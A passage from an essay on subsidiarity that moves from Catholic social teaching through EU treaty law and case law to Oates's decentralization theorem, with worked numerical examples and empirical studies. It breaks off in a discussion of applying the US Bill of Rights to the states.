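Suppose 600 dockworkers each pay €10 a month into a fund that gives €500 a month to any member too ill to work. The fund collects €6,000 a month, enough to support twelve sick members, and in an ordinary month ten are sick. A national insurer could offer the same cover for €8 a month. Under the negative half of subsidiarity, the state should not abolish the fund to save each member €2, because the fund already provides the support its members need, and they may think running it themselves is worth the extra money.

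Then influenza reaches the port and thirty members fall ill. The fund owes €15,000 a month and is €9,000 short. The positive half now applies, so leaving the fund alone would be a failure of duty. Dockworkers' funds in other ports might lend it money. If they cannot, the state could make a loan or cover the excess claims until the epidemic passes. The state should not use the crisis to take over the fund.

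If the port instead shrinks permanently, the fund might be left with 200 ageing members, of whom twenty are sick in an ordinary month. It would then owe €10,000 a month and collect €2,000, a gap that no temporary loan will close. Pius's concession about changed conditions then applies, so a larger body should take over sick pay, though the dockworkers could still visit sick colleagues and help them with claims.

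The case is hardest when the state agrees to cover the missing €8,000 indefinitely and, reasonably, attaches conditions to the money. The fund survives, but the state pays four-fifths of the benefits and writes most of the rules. The 1931 formula does not settle whether this is help or absorption. Benedict's emphasis on autonomy suggests asking whether the members still make decisions that matter, which is a better test than whether the fund still has its own name and office.

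### Other arguments for smaller bodies

Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli compare Catholic teaching with four other sources of the presumption in favor of smaller bodies. The differences appear when a smaller body is able to act but unwilling, as when a province could easily pay for schools for its poorest children but refuses.

Johannes Althusius, an early seventeenth-century Calvinist political thinker, thought political authority came from covenants among associations. In his view, the central government coordinates these associations by consent, so the province could veto a national school programme. Political Theology's *Subsidiarity from Below* describes a similar bottom-up order in Calvinist church government. The Synod of Emden declared in 1571 that no church should lord it over another, and it limited itself to matters that lower bodies could not resolve.

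Confederal thinkers in the American constitutional debates also favored a veto for member units, but mainly because they feared central tyranny. The province's poor children might object that the province itself is the source of their problem. Under the economic argument for local decisions, member units have no such veto, and a central government can overrule a province that free-rides on others.

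Under Catholic social teaching, the central government should step in, because subsidiarity combines a ban on absorption with a duty to help. The ban alone seems to protect the province, which is able to run the schools, but Leo XIII also required the state to act when a particular class suffers.

Liberal contractualists, who ask what terms free and equal people could reasonably accept, would look at the interests of each person affected. People have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their lives, and those who share circumstances or values have some claim to do so together. This supports local government in general but not this province in particular, and it might be a reason to give authority to a language community or a neighbourhood instead. Whether the province should have a veto, a vote or only a right to be heard would depend on the likely effects.

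Confucian thought closely parallels the two-part Catholic rule. Follesdal describes how Mencius, in the fourth century BC, assigned responsibility for people who could not support themselves first to the family, then to the community, and then to the ruler. Mencius, whom most rulers ignored, held that the ruler must keep granaries as a last resort and must not tax people so heavily that they could not meet their own duties.

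### Who decides that a smaller body has failed?

Pius gave the state the work of "directing, watching, urging, restraining" as occasion requires, so somebody has to judge what each occasion requires. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli observe that the Catholic account gives smaller bodies no veto and may leave interpretation to the centre, so the state can end up deciding when the limits on its own power apply. Subsidiarity cannot create a common hierarchy to settle who judges. The Catholic Church already has one, but political bodies that dispute one another's authority often do not.

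One Catholic reply is that natural law, the moral order that Catholic writers take to be accessible to reason, binds the state as well as the dockworkers' fund, so a state that absorbs a healthy association does wrong even if nobody can stop it. The Austrian theologian Johannes Messner, quoted by Moreland, adds that subsidiarity does not call for a weak state, because the more associations a society has, the more it needs an authority strong enough to look after the general interest. These are good reasons to let the state judge, but the fund still needs an independent court or some other outside check to give it a remedy when the state judges badly.

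The smaller community may itself be oppressive. Critics whom Follesdal cites complain that subsidiarity has supported unjust institutions, including the patriarchal family. Defenders within the tradition reply that families and associations have authority only because they serve their members, so subsidiarity protects the individual too. A father who beats his children cannot invoke it to keep the police out. Leo's exception for harmful associations rests on similar reasoning.

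This reply works for violence, which people widely agree is wrong, but less well where people disagree about what flourishing is. Pius wrote that mothers should work primarily at home or close to it. Someone who thinks this restricts women will call for outside help for a family that Pius would have considered in good order. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli therefore doubt that people who do not share the Church's view of the human good can be expected to accept its version of subsidiarity. They think human rights offer firmer common ground, since people agree more readily on preventing abuse than on the details of a good life.

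### Guilds under dictators

Pius wanted state policy to re-establish self-governing bodies for each industry and profession, in which workers and employers would cooperate. Authoritarian governments of the 1930s were building bodies that looked similar. Italy's fascist regime recognised one syndicate of workers and one of employers in each trade, charged everyone in the trade to fund them, and banned strikes. In *Quadragesimo Anno* Pius credited this system with "obvious advantages", including peaceful cooperation between classes and the repression of socialist organisations. He then reported that some observers feared the state was "substituting itself for free activity". Within weeks Mussolini's government dissolved Catholic youth associations, and Pius protested in another encyclical.

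In Austria, Engelbert Dollfuss, who had ruled without parliament since March 1933, appealed to Pius's teaching when he introduced a corporatist constitution in 1934. He departed from the encyclical by not respecting people's freedom to found associations and choose their rules, which Pius had insisted on. But Pius had also asked the state to help rebuild the guilds, and a government that sets up an association can easily control it.

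South African supporters of apartheid used the Calvinist tradition in a similar way, defending the so-called homelands with the Dutch theologian Abraham Kuyper's idea of "sovereignty in one's social circle". Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli reply that Kuyper meant voluntary communities, whereas the apartheid state drew up the units itself and forced black South Africans into them. The same objection applies to the corporations of the 1930s. If subsidiarity protects a group because its members act through it, it does not protect a group that the government invented and nobody may leave. By the early 1960s the Church had largely dropped the plan for guilds but kept the principle of subsidiarity.

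## Subsidiarity in EU law: when the Union may act

The European Union made subsidiarity a legal rule that judges can enforce. Member states first wrote the principle into a treaty at Maastricht to balance the Union's growing powers against their own sovereignty, as the European Parliament notes in *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025). They adopted only the negative half of the Catholic idea, so the rule restrains the Union where states can manage alone but does not oblige it to help a state that cannot.

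### Three tests

Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets three tests for EU laws. Under the first, conferral, the Union has only the powers that its members gave it in the treaties, and they keep all the others. Every law therefore needs a legal basis, which is a treaty article that authorises it. The legal basis also determines the voting rule. Most subjects require a qualified majority of governments, but on some, such as taxation, every government has a veto.

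Subsidiarity applies only in areas where the Union shares power with its member states, such as environmental policy, and not where the Union alone may legislate, as with customs duties. The Union may use a shared power only if the states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim through central, regional or local government, and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The first condition resembles Pius XI's test, and the second adds a comparison of results.

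Proportionality means that the content and form of an EU law must not go beyond what its aim requires. Judges use a similar test for limits on rights, but here it applies to the burden that EU legislation imposes.

### The price of a phone call abroad

In 2007 the Union capped the price of roaming, which is using a mobile phone on another country's network. Roaming calls had cost €1.15 a minute on average, more than five times the actual cost of the wholesale service. The Union capped both the retail price that customers pay their home operator and the wholesale price that the home operator pays the foreign network. Vodafone and three other operators challenged the caps in the English High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. The Court's *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010) summarises how the judges applied each test.

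On conferral, the Union relied on its power to align national laws when differences between them could obstruct the internal market, where goods and services move freely between member states. High prices are not themselves a difference between laws, but the judges found that governments were under pressure to cap retail prices and would probably do so in different ways, without limiting wholesale prices. This would have distorted competition, and its likelihood was enough to give the Union competence.

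The link between the two prices decided the subsidiarity question. If Germany capped the retail price at 50 cents a minute while a Spanish network charged German operators 60 cents, the operators would lose ten cents on every minute, and Germany has no authority over the Spanish network. Spain has that authority but little reason to use it, since foreigners pay the charge. The judges held that the Union's lawmakers "could legitimately take the view" that the market needed a common approach. Miguel Poiares Maduro, the Advocate General in the case (an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the judges), had put more weight on Spain's weak incentive to act. He argued that national politics tends to neglect cross-border activity because many of the people who gain from it vote elsewhere.

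The operators' best argument on proportionality was that a wholesale cap alone would have been milder. The judges replied that operators might have kept the savings, because few customers choose a provider for its roaming prices. They also noted that the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, had exhaustively studied the alternatives, and that the caps were due to expire.

*Vodafone* is a favourable case for the Union, because one state's regulator could not regulate half of the problem. The second test is harder to apply to the many EU laws on matters that each state could regulate within its own borders, such as working hours or the flavour of cigarettes.

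### Yellow and orange cards

Since 2009 national parliaments have been able to object before a law is passed. The *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires the Commission to send them each draft law with a detailed statement of why the Union should act, supported by figures where possible. A parliament then has eight weeks to send a reasoned opinion explaining why the draft breaches subsidiarity. Each national parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, so the 27 member states have 54 votes in total.

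Under the "yellow card", the Commission must review a draft if the objections amount to a third of the votes, now 18, or a quarter for drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice. It may then keep, amend or withdraw the draft, but must give reasons. The "orange card" requires a majority of the votes, now 28, and applies only to the ordinary legislative procedure. If the Commission keeps its proposal after this review, the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must consider the objection before they finish their first reading. Either can then stop the proposal, the Council by 55 per cent of its members and the Parliament by a majority of votes cast. This adds little to their existing powers, since a proposal that so many governments or members opposed would normally fail anyway.

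National parliaments have shown three yellow cards and no orange ones, by the European Parliament's count of November 2025. The first, in 2012, concerned a proposal on how the right to strike relates to companies' freedom to do business across borders. Parliaments with 19 votes objected, one more than needed. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but denied that it breached subsidiarity and said it lacked political support. Since the proposal needed every government's agreement, it might well have failed without the card.

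The second yellow card, in 2013, was against a proposal for a European public prosecutor who would pursue fraud against the Union's budget. Parliaments with 18 votes objected, above the lower threshold of 14. The Commission kept the proposal. Governments could not agree on it unanimously, and in 2017 twenty of them set up the office among themselves.

In 2016, the proposal that drew the third yellow card divided member states largely by income. The Commission wanted posted workers, whom an employer sends temporarily to another state, to receive the same pay as local workers, not just the legal minimum. Fourteen parliamentary chambers from eleven states objected. All of those states except Denmark were in central and eastern Europe, where lower wages gave firms an advantage. The Commission replied that posting is by its nature a cross-border matter and kept the proposal, which became law in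 2018.

National parliaments have since used the procedure less. According to the European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), they sent 84 reasoned opinions in 2013, none in 2019 and 14 in 2024. Sweden's parliament sent six of those 14. The most contested proposal of 2024, on a common method of calculating large companies' taxable income, drew objections worth six votes, a third of what a yellow card requires. The Commission has promised a joint reply to any set of objections worth seven votes, one more than this proposal drew.

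The European Parliament blames the short deadline, among other things, and wants twelve weeks instead of eight. It also complains that there is little evidence that the European Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to reasoned opinions. The Commission replies in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) that formal changes to the procedure would need a new treaty, and that it may be more effective for the Parliament and the Council to act on the objections than for the Commission to rewrite its draft. That is a fair description of how EU laws change, but it leaves the Commission with little to lose from ignoring an objection.

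### What the Court of Justice checks

A state that fails to block a law politically can ask the Court of Justice to annul it. The court set the pattern for such cases in 1996, when the United Kingdom challenged a working time directive that capped the average week at 48 hours. The court reasoned that once the Council had found it necessary to harmonise the protection of workers' health and safety, that aim "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". Almost any harmonising law passes on this reasoning, because no state can harmonise Europe's laws by itself. In the same judgment, the court did strike out a clause that made Sunday the usual day of rest, because the Council had not explained why resting on Sunday was better for workers' health than resting on any other day.

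The court used similar reasoning in 2001 about a directive on patents for biotechnological inventions. According to CVCE's *The exercise of powers*, it held that states could not achieve the directive's objective alone, and that its scale and effects favoured action by the whole Community (now the Union).

*Estonia v Parliament and Council* (2015) concerned an EU directive that limited what states could require small companies to put in their annual accounts. Estonia wanted to require more, and complained that nobody had examined its particular situation. The Court of Justice held that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's powers based on the circumstances of any one state. The test is whether the Union as a whole can do better, so a state cannot win by proving that it does not need the Union's help. This is a sensible rule for a union of 27 states, which could hardly legislate if one well-run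 administration were enough to block every common rule.

A year later, in *Philip Morris*, tobacco companies challenged a ban on menthol and other flavoured cigarettes, arguing that each state could protect its own smokers' health. The judges accepted that this might be true, but the directive also aimed to make the tobacco market work smoothly, and they treated the two aims as interdependent. If some states banned menthol and others allowed it, the market would remain divided. The judges described their task as checking whether lawmakers were entitled to conclude, from a detailed statement of reasons, that the Union could do better than the states. They were willing to find those reasons in the Commission's proposal and impact assessment, even where the text of the law said little.

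The Court of Justice has never annulled an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. In 2024, France's National Assembly became the first national parliament to use its right under Protocol 2 to go to court over subsidiarity. It challenged a regulation that makes states share responsibility for asylum seekers, partly by relocating them. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges to hear only one of the Assembly's five claims and to reject it. That claim was that states could have managed the arrivals better themselves. The judges have not yet ruled.

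### Minimum wages and the limits of competence

States have had more success arguing that the Union had no power at all. Denmark asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul a 2022 directive on adequate minimum wages, relying on a treaty article that excludes pay and the right of association from the Union's powers over social policy. According to the Court's *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025), the judges held that the exclusion covers direct interference with pay but not every measure that affects wages, because otherwise the Union's power over working conditions would mean very little.

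The court found that two of the directive's rules interfered directly. One listed criteria that states with a statutory minimum wage had to use when setting it, and the other barred those states from letting automatic indexation reduce the wage. The court annulled both rules and upheld the rest of the directive, including the duty to promote collective bargaining. Hurst notes in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp* that Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou had wanted the whole directive annulled. Denmark, which challenged the directive, has no statutory minimum wage, so neither annulled rule had applied to it.

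A finding that the Union lacks a power ends the matter, however useful the law might be, whereas subsidiarity requires a judgement about whether the Union or its member states would do the job better. Disputes over a law's legal basis also matter because some legal bases require unanimity, which gives each state a veto. Poland argued that seven climate laws needed unanimity because they were mainly fiscal or affected its energy supply. The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed all seven actions in *Treibhausgasemissionen* (2026), holding that the legal basis depends on a law's aim and content, not on its likely effects, which any court could only guess at in advance. Judges who take this view of effects are unlikely to second-guess lawmakers on whether "scale or effects" favour action by the Union. Germany's constitutional court does not accept that the Court of Justice alone decides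 where the Union's powers end.

### Davies's objection

The legal scholar Gareth Davies argued in 2006 that subsidiarity is the wrong idea for protecting states. The test takes the Union's aim as given and compares two ways of achieving it. It does not allow for the possibility that a legitimate aim is not worth the loss of local self-government.

Suppose the Union wants shops everywhere to keep the same opening hours, so that chains can operate more cheaply across borders. Put the gain at 2 units if the Union acts and 1 if states try to coordinate, and the loss to towns that want to choose their own hours at 10. Union action passes the subsidiarity test because 2 is more than 1, and the loss of 10 is not counted. Davies thought a serious form of proportionality would be better, because judges would ask whether the gain justifies the intrusion on the states. When the judges applied the proportionality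 test in *Vodafone*, however, they weighed the benefit to consumers against the cost to operators and gave no separate weight to national regulators' freedom to decide.

One reply is that courts can review the reasons for a law even if they cannot weigh its value. In October 2024, for example, the Court of Justice annulled a rule that made lorries return to their home state every eight weeks. It did so because lawmakers, who had added the rule during negotiations, could not show the data on which they had based it. The court did not decide whether the rule was disproportionate. Ćapeta proposes something similar for subsidiarity. In her view, harmonisation is a tool and should never be the goal, so lawmakers must explain, in "tailor made" terms, why a particular problem needs action by the Union.

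Her proposal would prevent the circular reasoning of the working-time case, and it seems a clear improvement. But it would not protect the towns, because cheaper retailing is a genuine aim and good data could show that only common hours would achieve it.

The other reply is to leave the weighing to politics. A national parliament may care about the 10 units, and its members can object on that ground whatever they call it. Several of the objections to the strike proposal were really about competence or policy, and the proposal still failed. But that is one success in three attempts, and the legal procedure is narrower than the politics. The EU's General Court held in 2024 that Protocol 2 gives national parliaments a role on subsidiarity but not on proportionality. They therefore have no formal right to raise the question that Davies thinks matters most.

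### Deference upwards and downwards

EU lawmakers are supposed to apply subsidiarity before they act, to decide whether the Union should legislate, whereas the margin of appreciation determines how strictly the Strasbourg court reviews what a state has already done.

Because of this difference, judicial deference has opposite effects in the two courts. When the Strasbourg judges defer to a national parliament, the state keeps its rule. Deference in a Luxembourg subsidiarity case favours the Union's legislature and the state loses, so a government that wants more freedom benefits from stricter review there.

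Disagreement between states also has opposite effects in the two systems. The lack of a common European view of morals was a reason in *Handyside* to leave the matter to each country, while the prospect of differing national rules was a reason in *Vodafone* and *Philip Morris* for the Union to adopt a single rule. The Convention sets minimum standards and can allow variety above them, but a common market may stop working if its members regulate the same product in incompatible ways.

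## The economic case for local decisions: Oates's decentralization theorem

Davies complained that the legal test for EU subsidiarity ignores what towns lose when they must all follow one rule. The decentralization theorem, which the American economist Wallace Oates set out in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, starts from that loss. Most later economic work on federal systems builds on the theorem.

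The theorem concerns a public service that everyone in a district receives in the same amount, such as police protection. It makes four assumptions:

- People in different districts want different amounts of the service.
- A central government has to provide one uniform amount everywhere.
- There are no spillovers, meaning that one district's service neither helps nor harms people in another.
- There are no economies of scale, so the central government cannot provide the service more cheaply.

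Local provision then "weakly dominates" central provision (Lipatov and Weichenrieder 2016, *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*), meaning it is never worse and may be better. Each district could pick the same uniform amount as the centre, at the same cost and without affecting anyone else. If a district that serves its residents well picks a different amount, its residents must be better off. The last two assumptions cover roughly what the EU treaty calls "scale or effects", so the theorem favours local decisions where the treaty gives the Union least reason to act.

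### Two towns and their libraries

Suppose a farming town and a university town each decide how many hours a day to open their own library. An hour is worth 4 units to the farming town and 8 to the university town. Opening for g hours costs g²/2, so each extra hour costs more than the one before. A town's net gain is a × g − g²/2, where a is the value of an hour to that town.

A town gains the most by keeping its library open until the next hour costs as much as it is worth, which happens when g equals a. The farming town opens its library for 4 hours and gains 8. The university town opens its library for 8 hours and gains 32, so the combined gain is 40. A central government that must set the same hours in both towns does best with 6. The farming town then gains 6 and the university town 30, for a combined gain of 36. Each town loses 2, the farming town because it pays for extra hours that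 cost more than they are worth to it, and the university town because its library closes too early.

The loss from uniformity is the square of the difference between the two values of a, divided by four. If an hour were worth 5 units in one town and 7 in the other, the loss would fall from 4 to 1. The case for local control is therefore weak when tastes differ only slightly. In the original example, a central government that could run libraries 10 per cent more cheaply would reach 40 with uniform hours, matching the total under local control.

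### When benefits cross the boundary

Now suppose residents can also use the other town's library, where an hour is worth a share k of an hour at home. If k = 0.5, for example, it is worth half as much. The farming town still chooses 4 hours and the university town 8, because each ignores its library's benefit to the other town's residents. The farming town's residents gain an extra 4 × 8k and the university town's an extra 8 × 4k, so the total under local choice rises to 40 + 64k.

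A central government counts the neighbours' benefit, so it sets longer hours. Its best uniform choice is 6(1 + k) hours, which yields 36(1 + k)². This is more than local choice yields when k is above about 0.24. At k = 0.5, the uniform rule yields 81 and local choice yields 72.

But nothing in the example explains why the centre has to treat the two towns alike. If it can set different hours, at k = 0.5 it opens the farming town's library for 8 hours and the university town's for 10, and the total reaches 82. In general, a centre that can set different hours reaches 40 + 64k + 40k². Local choice falls short of that by 40k², and the uniform rule by 4(1 − k)². So if the centre also knows what people want and tries to provide it, it matches the towns when there are no spillovers and beats them when there are any. Oates's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of uniformity.

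Oates's own remedy for spillovers was the matching grant, under which the central government pays a fixed share of the cost of a town's service and the town still decides how much to provide. At k = 0.5, grants covering half of the farming town's costs and a fifth of the university town's would lead them to choose 8 and 10 hours on their own. But to set the right grants, the central government must know how much each town values the other's library, and with that knowledge it could set the hours directly. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in their survey *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, add that some spillovers are so large that no finite grant corrects them, and that they know of no empirical study measuring how much matching grants improve welfare.

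### What a central government knows and wants

If central government can vary services between districts, the case for local decisions must rest on some other disadvantage of central provision, such as the centre knowing less about what residents want. Faguet (2004), in *Does decentralization increase government responsiveness to local needs?*, assumes that a local government knows what its residents want, while the centre judges this correctly only with probability p. The centre, however, can provide the service at a fraction α of the local cost. In the simplest version of the model, where a centre that misjudges a district sees no demand there, citizens prefer local provision if α is greater than p. For example, if central provision costs 80 per cent as much as local provision, citizens prefer local provision when the centre judges their wants correctly less than 80 per cent of the time.

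The other possible explanation is politics. In *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, Besley and Coate (1999) assume that the centre can treat districts differently, but that a legislature with one elected member from each district makes its decisions. A common tax pays for everything, so with two districts, each pays only half the cost of what it receives. In one version of the model, a randomly chosen member decides for both districts.

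Applied to the libraries, this yields a total of zero when there are no spillovers, whichever member is in charge. If it is the farming town's member, she opens her own town's library for 8 hours, because the other town pays half the bill, and closes the university town's. Her town gains 16 and the other loses 16. If the university town's member is in charge, the gain and the loss are both 64. With spillovers, a member whose voters use the neighbouring library has a reason to keep it open. The total then rises to 128k, which exceeds the total under local choice once k passes 0.625, a much higher threshold than the 0.24 of the uniform rule.

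| Share k that crosses the boundary | Local choice | Uniform centre | Centre free to differentiate | One member decides for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 36 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 56.25 | 58.5 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 81 | 82 | 64 |
| 1 | 104 | 144 | 144 | 128 |

A more cooperative legislature does not solve the problem. If the members maximise their joint gain, voters gain by electing someone who wants more spending than they do, since others will share the cost. Without spillovers, each town in the example does best by electing a member who values library hours twice as highly as its voters do. The libraries then open for 8 and 16 hours, and the total is again zero.

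Besley and Coate thus reach much of Oates's conclusion by a different argument. Local provision is better when spillovers are weak, and central provision tends to be better when they are strong. Their argument also favours local provision when spillovers are weak and districts have identical tastes, a case in which Oates's uniform rule would cause no loss of welfare.

Other models complicate this trade-off. In Ben Lockwood's 2002 model of bargaining in a legislature, greater differences in taste do not always strengthen the case for local decisions, as Arnold and Sieg (2023) note in *Policy Decentralization in the Post-Prohibition Era*. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, found that greater spillovers do not always strengthen the case for central decisions. The theorem identifies useful factors to consider, but whether each one favours local or central decisions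 can depend on how the central government makes its decisions.

### Moving to a town that suits you

Oates treats each district as if its residents agreed. If half the people in each town valued library hours at 4 and half at 8, both towns would settle on 6 hours and local choice would yield 36, no better than a national rule. Local choice would do better only if people with similar tastes lived in the same town.

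Charles Tiebout had suggested in 1956 how that might happen. If many towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, people can move to the one they like best, which economists call voting with one's feet. In the example, the 4s would gather in one town and the 8s in the other, and the total would rise to 40.

Free movement is not enough to guarantee this outcome. Agrawal and colleagues describe models in which people move freely and vote on local services, yet end up in mixed towns of the wrong size. The models that do reach the ideal result add competing developers who build whole communities and charge an entry fee, which the survey calls generally unrealistic. Faguet objects more fundamentally that Tiebout imagined fixed governments and mobile people, whereas over a typical term of four or five years most people stay put and the government changes. On this view, elections do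 more than moving does to match services to what residents want.

The evidence on sorting is mixed. Eberts and Gronberg found in 1981 that incomes varied less within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts to choose from, and Banzhaf and Walsh found in 2008 that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen. But Rhode and Strumpf found in 2003 that American communities had grown more alike over time, when they should have grown more different if sorting were the main force. People also move for work, and an employer may need workers who want quite different things from a town.

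### Liquor laws after Prohibition

The end of national Prohibition in December 1933 gave economists an unusually good test of the theorem. The states took over liquor regulation, and some set a single statewide rule while others let counties or towns vote. Localities held 5,140 such votes between 1934 and 1939.

Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee (2002), in *Endogenous Policy Decentralization*, asked whether states with more varied tastes were more likely to let localities choose their own liquor policy. To estimate tastes in counties that never had a vote, they used the counties that did to work out how religion, income and other characteristics predicted a "wet" policy, which allowed shops to sell liquor, or a "dry" one. Having more Catholics or Lutherans made a county more likely to be wet, and having more Baptists or Methodists made it less likely. They then applied the estimates to about 3,100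 counties in 48 states. Five states later switched from a statewide rule to local choice, and the estimates correctly predicted 87 per cent of the policies their counties adopted, compared with 67 per cent for guessing "dry" every time.

The second step compared states in five different years between 1935 and 1970. States were more likely to allow local choice when the minority felt strongly, whether it was the wets in a dry state or the drys in a wet one. An increase of one standard deviation in the strength of minority feeling, a typical difference between states, raised the probability of local choice by about 56 percentage points. The average taste in a state made no significant difference. States where liquor retailers were likely to be a strong lobby were less likely to decentralize, perhaps because legislators who control the rules also attract the contributions.

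This is strong evidence that varied tastes lead states to decentralize, but weaker evidence that people benefit from it. In the study's model, legislators from minority districts get local choice in exchange for favours to their colleagues, and such a bargain does not necessarily benefit everyone it affects.

Arnold and Sieg then estimated the benefit in Texas. They used 102 votes in the state legislature from 1931 to 1937 and county referendums held up to 1952 to infer how strict an alcohol policy voters in each county wanted. They measured welfare as a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the policy and what voters prefer. The best statewide policy would have removed 43 per cent of the loss under Prohibition's dry rules, and the best policy for each of the 254 counties would have removed 79 per cent.

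The theorem more or less guarantees the direction of that result, since the 2023 draft found only small spillovers between counties. The draft adds an estimate of the size of the gain. It also answers the usual objection to assuming a uniform central policy, because Prohibition had tried to impose a uniform national rule. But it compares ideal policies, while real counties chose in referendums that mostly offered either the old dry rule or beer and wine. It also leaves out tax revenue and differences in enforcement costs. Arnold and Sieg's revised paper, *The Decentralization of Liquor Policies in Texas during the Post-Prohibition Era*, published in a journal in 2026, reports significant spillovers but still predicts notable gains from local choice.

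### Schools and sewers in Bolivia

Bolivia decentralized abruptly in 1994. The government doubled the municipalities' share of national tax revenue to 20 per cent and distributed the money among them by population. It also gave them the local schools, clinics, roads and irrigation works, and created 198 new municipalities, for a total of 311. The three largest cities' share of the money that went to municipalities fell from 86 per cent to 27 per cent. In the three years before the reform, half of the municipalities had received no public investment.

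Faguet used data from 1987 to 1996 to compare investment in every municipality before and after the reform and test whether the changes followed need. Investment in education rose most where more people were illiterate, and spending on water and sanitation rose most where more people lacked sewerage. The smallest and poorest municipalities accounted for most of the change.

Two kinds of spending did not consistently follow need. Urban development money went to places that already had more markets and sports facilities, and it rose with the number of private firms, which often win the contracts. In water management, which includes reservoirs and storm drains, local governments responded to need except in the places with the least access to water. Faguet suggests that a small municipality can't afford its first reservoir or treatment plant but can afford to extend an existing system. If he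 is right, this is a case of the central cost advantage that Oates assumed did not exist.

Bolivia's reform is hard to interpret because it moved money and power at the same time. A central government could have kept control of the same funds and divided them by population, and the poorest places would still have received far more than before, so the link between spending and need within each sector is better evidence for local knowledge than the overall shift of funds. Faguet's later chapter, *Decentralization & Responsiveness Across Bolivia*, extended the data to 2007 and again found large changes in investment, although it adds that local governments were capable of systematic corruption and ineptitude as well as good service.

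A Norwegian reform separates the two effects more cleanly. Municipalities depended on fixed central grants, and the government relaxed its rules on how they divided the money between services. Agrawal and colleagues report that spending then began to follow local demand. Because the reform changed how freely municipalities could choose, this result supports Oates's central claim more directly than the evidence from Bolivia does.

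### When the local taste is to exclude

All of these calculations add up gains and losses across towns, so the total can rise even when one town loses. At k = 0.5, moving from local choice to uniform library hours raises the total from 72 to 81, but if each town pays for its own library, the farming town's gain falls from 24 to 13.5. The university town could compensate the farming town and still be better off, but the theorem does not require it to.

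The sum also includes preferences regardless of their content, so a preference for segregated schools counts in the same way as a preference for longer library hours. Suppose a town of 100 people considers barring ten of them from the swimming pool. Each of the other ninety gains 1 unit of welfare from their absence, and each of the ten loses 5. The total is 90 − 50 = 40, so exclusion counts as a benefit of local choice, and a national rule that opens the pool counts as a loss of 40.

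Majority rule can make this worse. If each of the ten lost 20 units, exclusion would reduce the total by 110, but ninety people would still have reason to vote for it. An economist can call that a failure of local politics, because the theorem assumes that a district chooses what is best for its residents as a whole. The first case is more troubling because the town's choice maximises the total.

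Counting outsiders' views does not reliably help the ten swimmers. Strumpf and Oberholzer-Gee acknowledge that some dry voters may have wanted to ban liquor in every county because they thought drinking immoral, and Arnold and Sieg treat such distress at other people's drinking as a possible spillover. On that approach, outsiders who are appalled by the exclusion at the pool strengthen the case for a national rule, while those who approve of it weaken that case. The swimmers' access then depends on how many outsiders take each side and how strongly they feel.

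One could exclude from the sum any preference about how other people live or who may join in. Dworkin similarly argued that rights rule out certain reasons for acting, and Letsas applied his idea to the Strasbourg court. Excluding these preferences would deal with the pool, but in practice they are hard to separate from others. A voter who wants a dry county may believe drinking is a sin, worry about drunk drivers, or both, and no one can tell which from the vote.

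A simpler reply is to remove every option that violates a right, however many people favour it, before comparing local and central provision. Exclusion from the pool then never enters the calculation. Towns can still choose among the remaining options. If everyone had a right to a library that opened at least five hours a day, the farming town would have to add an hour and its gain would fall from 8 to 7.5. With no spillovers, the total would be 39.5, still better than the 36 of a uniform rule.

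The reply works, but it means the theorem no longer covers the most contested decisions. With a minimum of eight hours, both libraries would open for eight hours whether the towns or the centre decided, and the total would be 32 either way. Local choice would have no advantage, and Oates's theory doesn't determine whether the proper minimum is five hours or eight. The towns also can't each decide what the rights are, because a town that wants to exclude people could leave their right off the list. Someone with authority over all the towns has to set and enforce that limit.

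## A central guarantee of rights: applying the US Bill of Rights to the states

In the United States, federal judges set and enforce most of the limits on what a town or state may do to its people. They draw these limits from the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the federal Constitution, which the states ratified in 1791. The amendments originally restrained only the federal government, but judges now apply most of them to state and local governments through a doctrine called incorporation, which sets a national minimum for rights.

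### Why have a national minimum?

James Madison, who drafted the Bill of Rights, thought majorities more dangerous in small societies than in large ones. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed Constitution, he argued that a small society has few factions, so one of them can more easily become a majority and oppress the rest.

Suppose ten counties have 1,000 voters each, and a sect that wants to close rival churches has 600 supporters in one county and 100 in each of the others. It can win any vote in its home county, but nationally it has only 1,500 of 10,000 votes, and voters from the rival churches have no reason to join it. In 1789 Madison proposed an amendment that would have barred states from violating freedom of conscience, freedom of the press or the right to a jury in criminal trials. He thought it the most valuable amendment on his list, but the Senate rejected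 it.

Madison's argument is about likelihood, so it allows for exceptions. If a sect had 70 per cent of the nation's voters but only 20 per cent of one county's, the national government would be the threat to people outside the sect, and the county would be their refuge. A rights floor handles this case better than a general national power over religion would, because it stops the county from closing churches without allowing Congress to close them.

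The other main argument is that citizenship of a country should carry the same basic rights everywhere in it. Someone who moves from Ohio to Louisiana is still an American and should keep the right to a fair trial. Tiebout's idea that people can move to a better-governed town is little help to a prisoner, who can't move.

### From a Baltimore wharf to the Fourteenth Amendment

In *Barron v. Baltimore* (1833), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Bill of Rights did not bind the states or their cities. John Barron owned a wharf in Baltimore. The city diverted streams during street works, and silt built up around the wharf until ships could no longer reach it. Barron claimed compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. In rejecting his claim, Chief Justice John Marshall observed that the Constitution mentions the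 states expressly where it limits them, and that people had demanded the amendments because they feared the new federal government.

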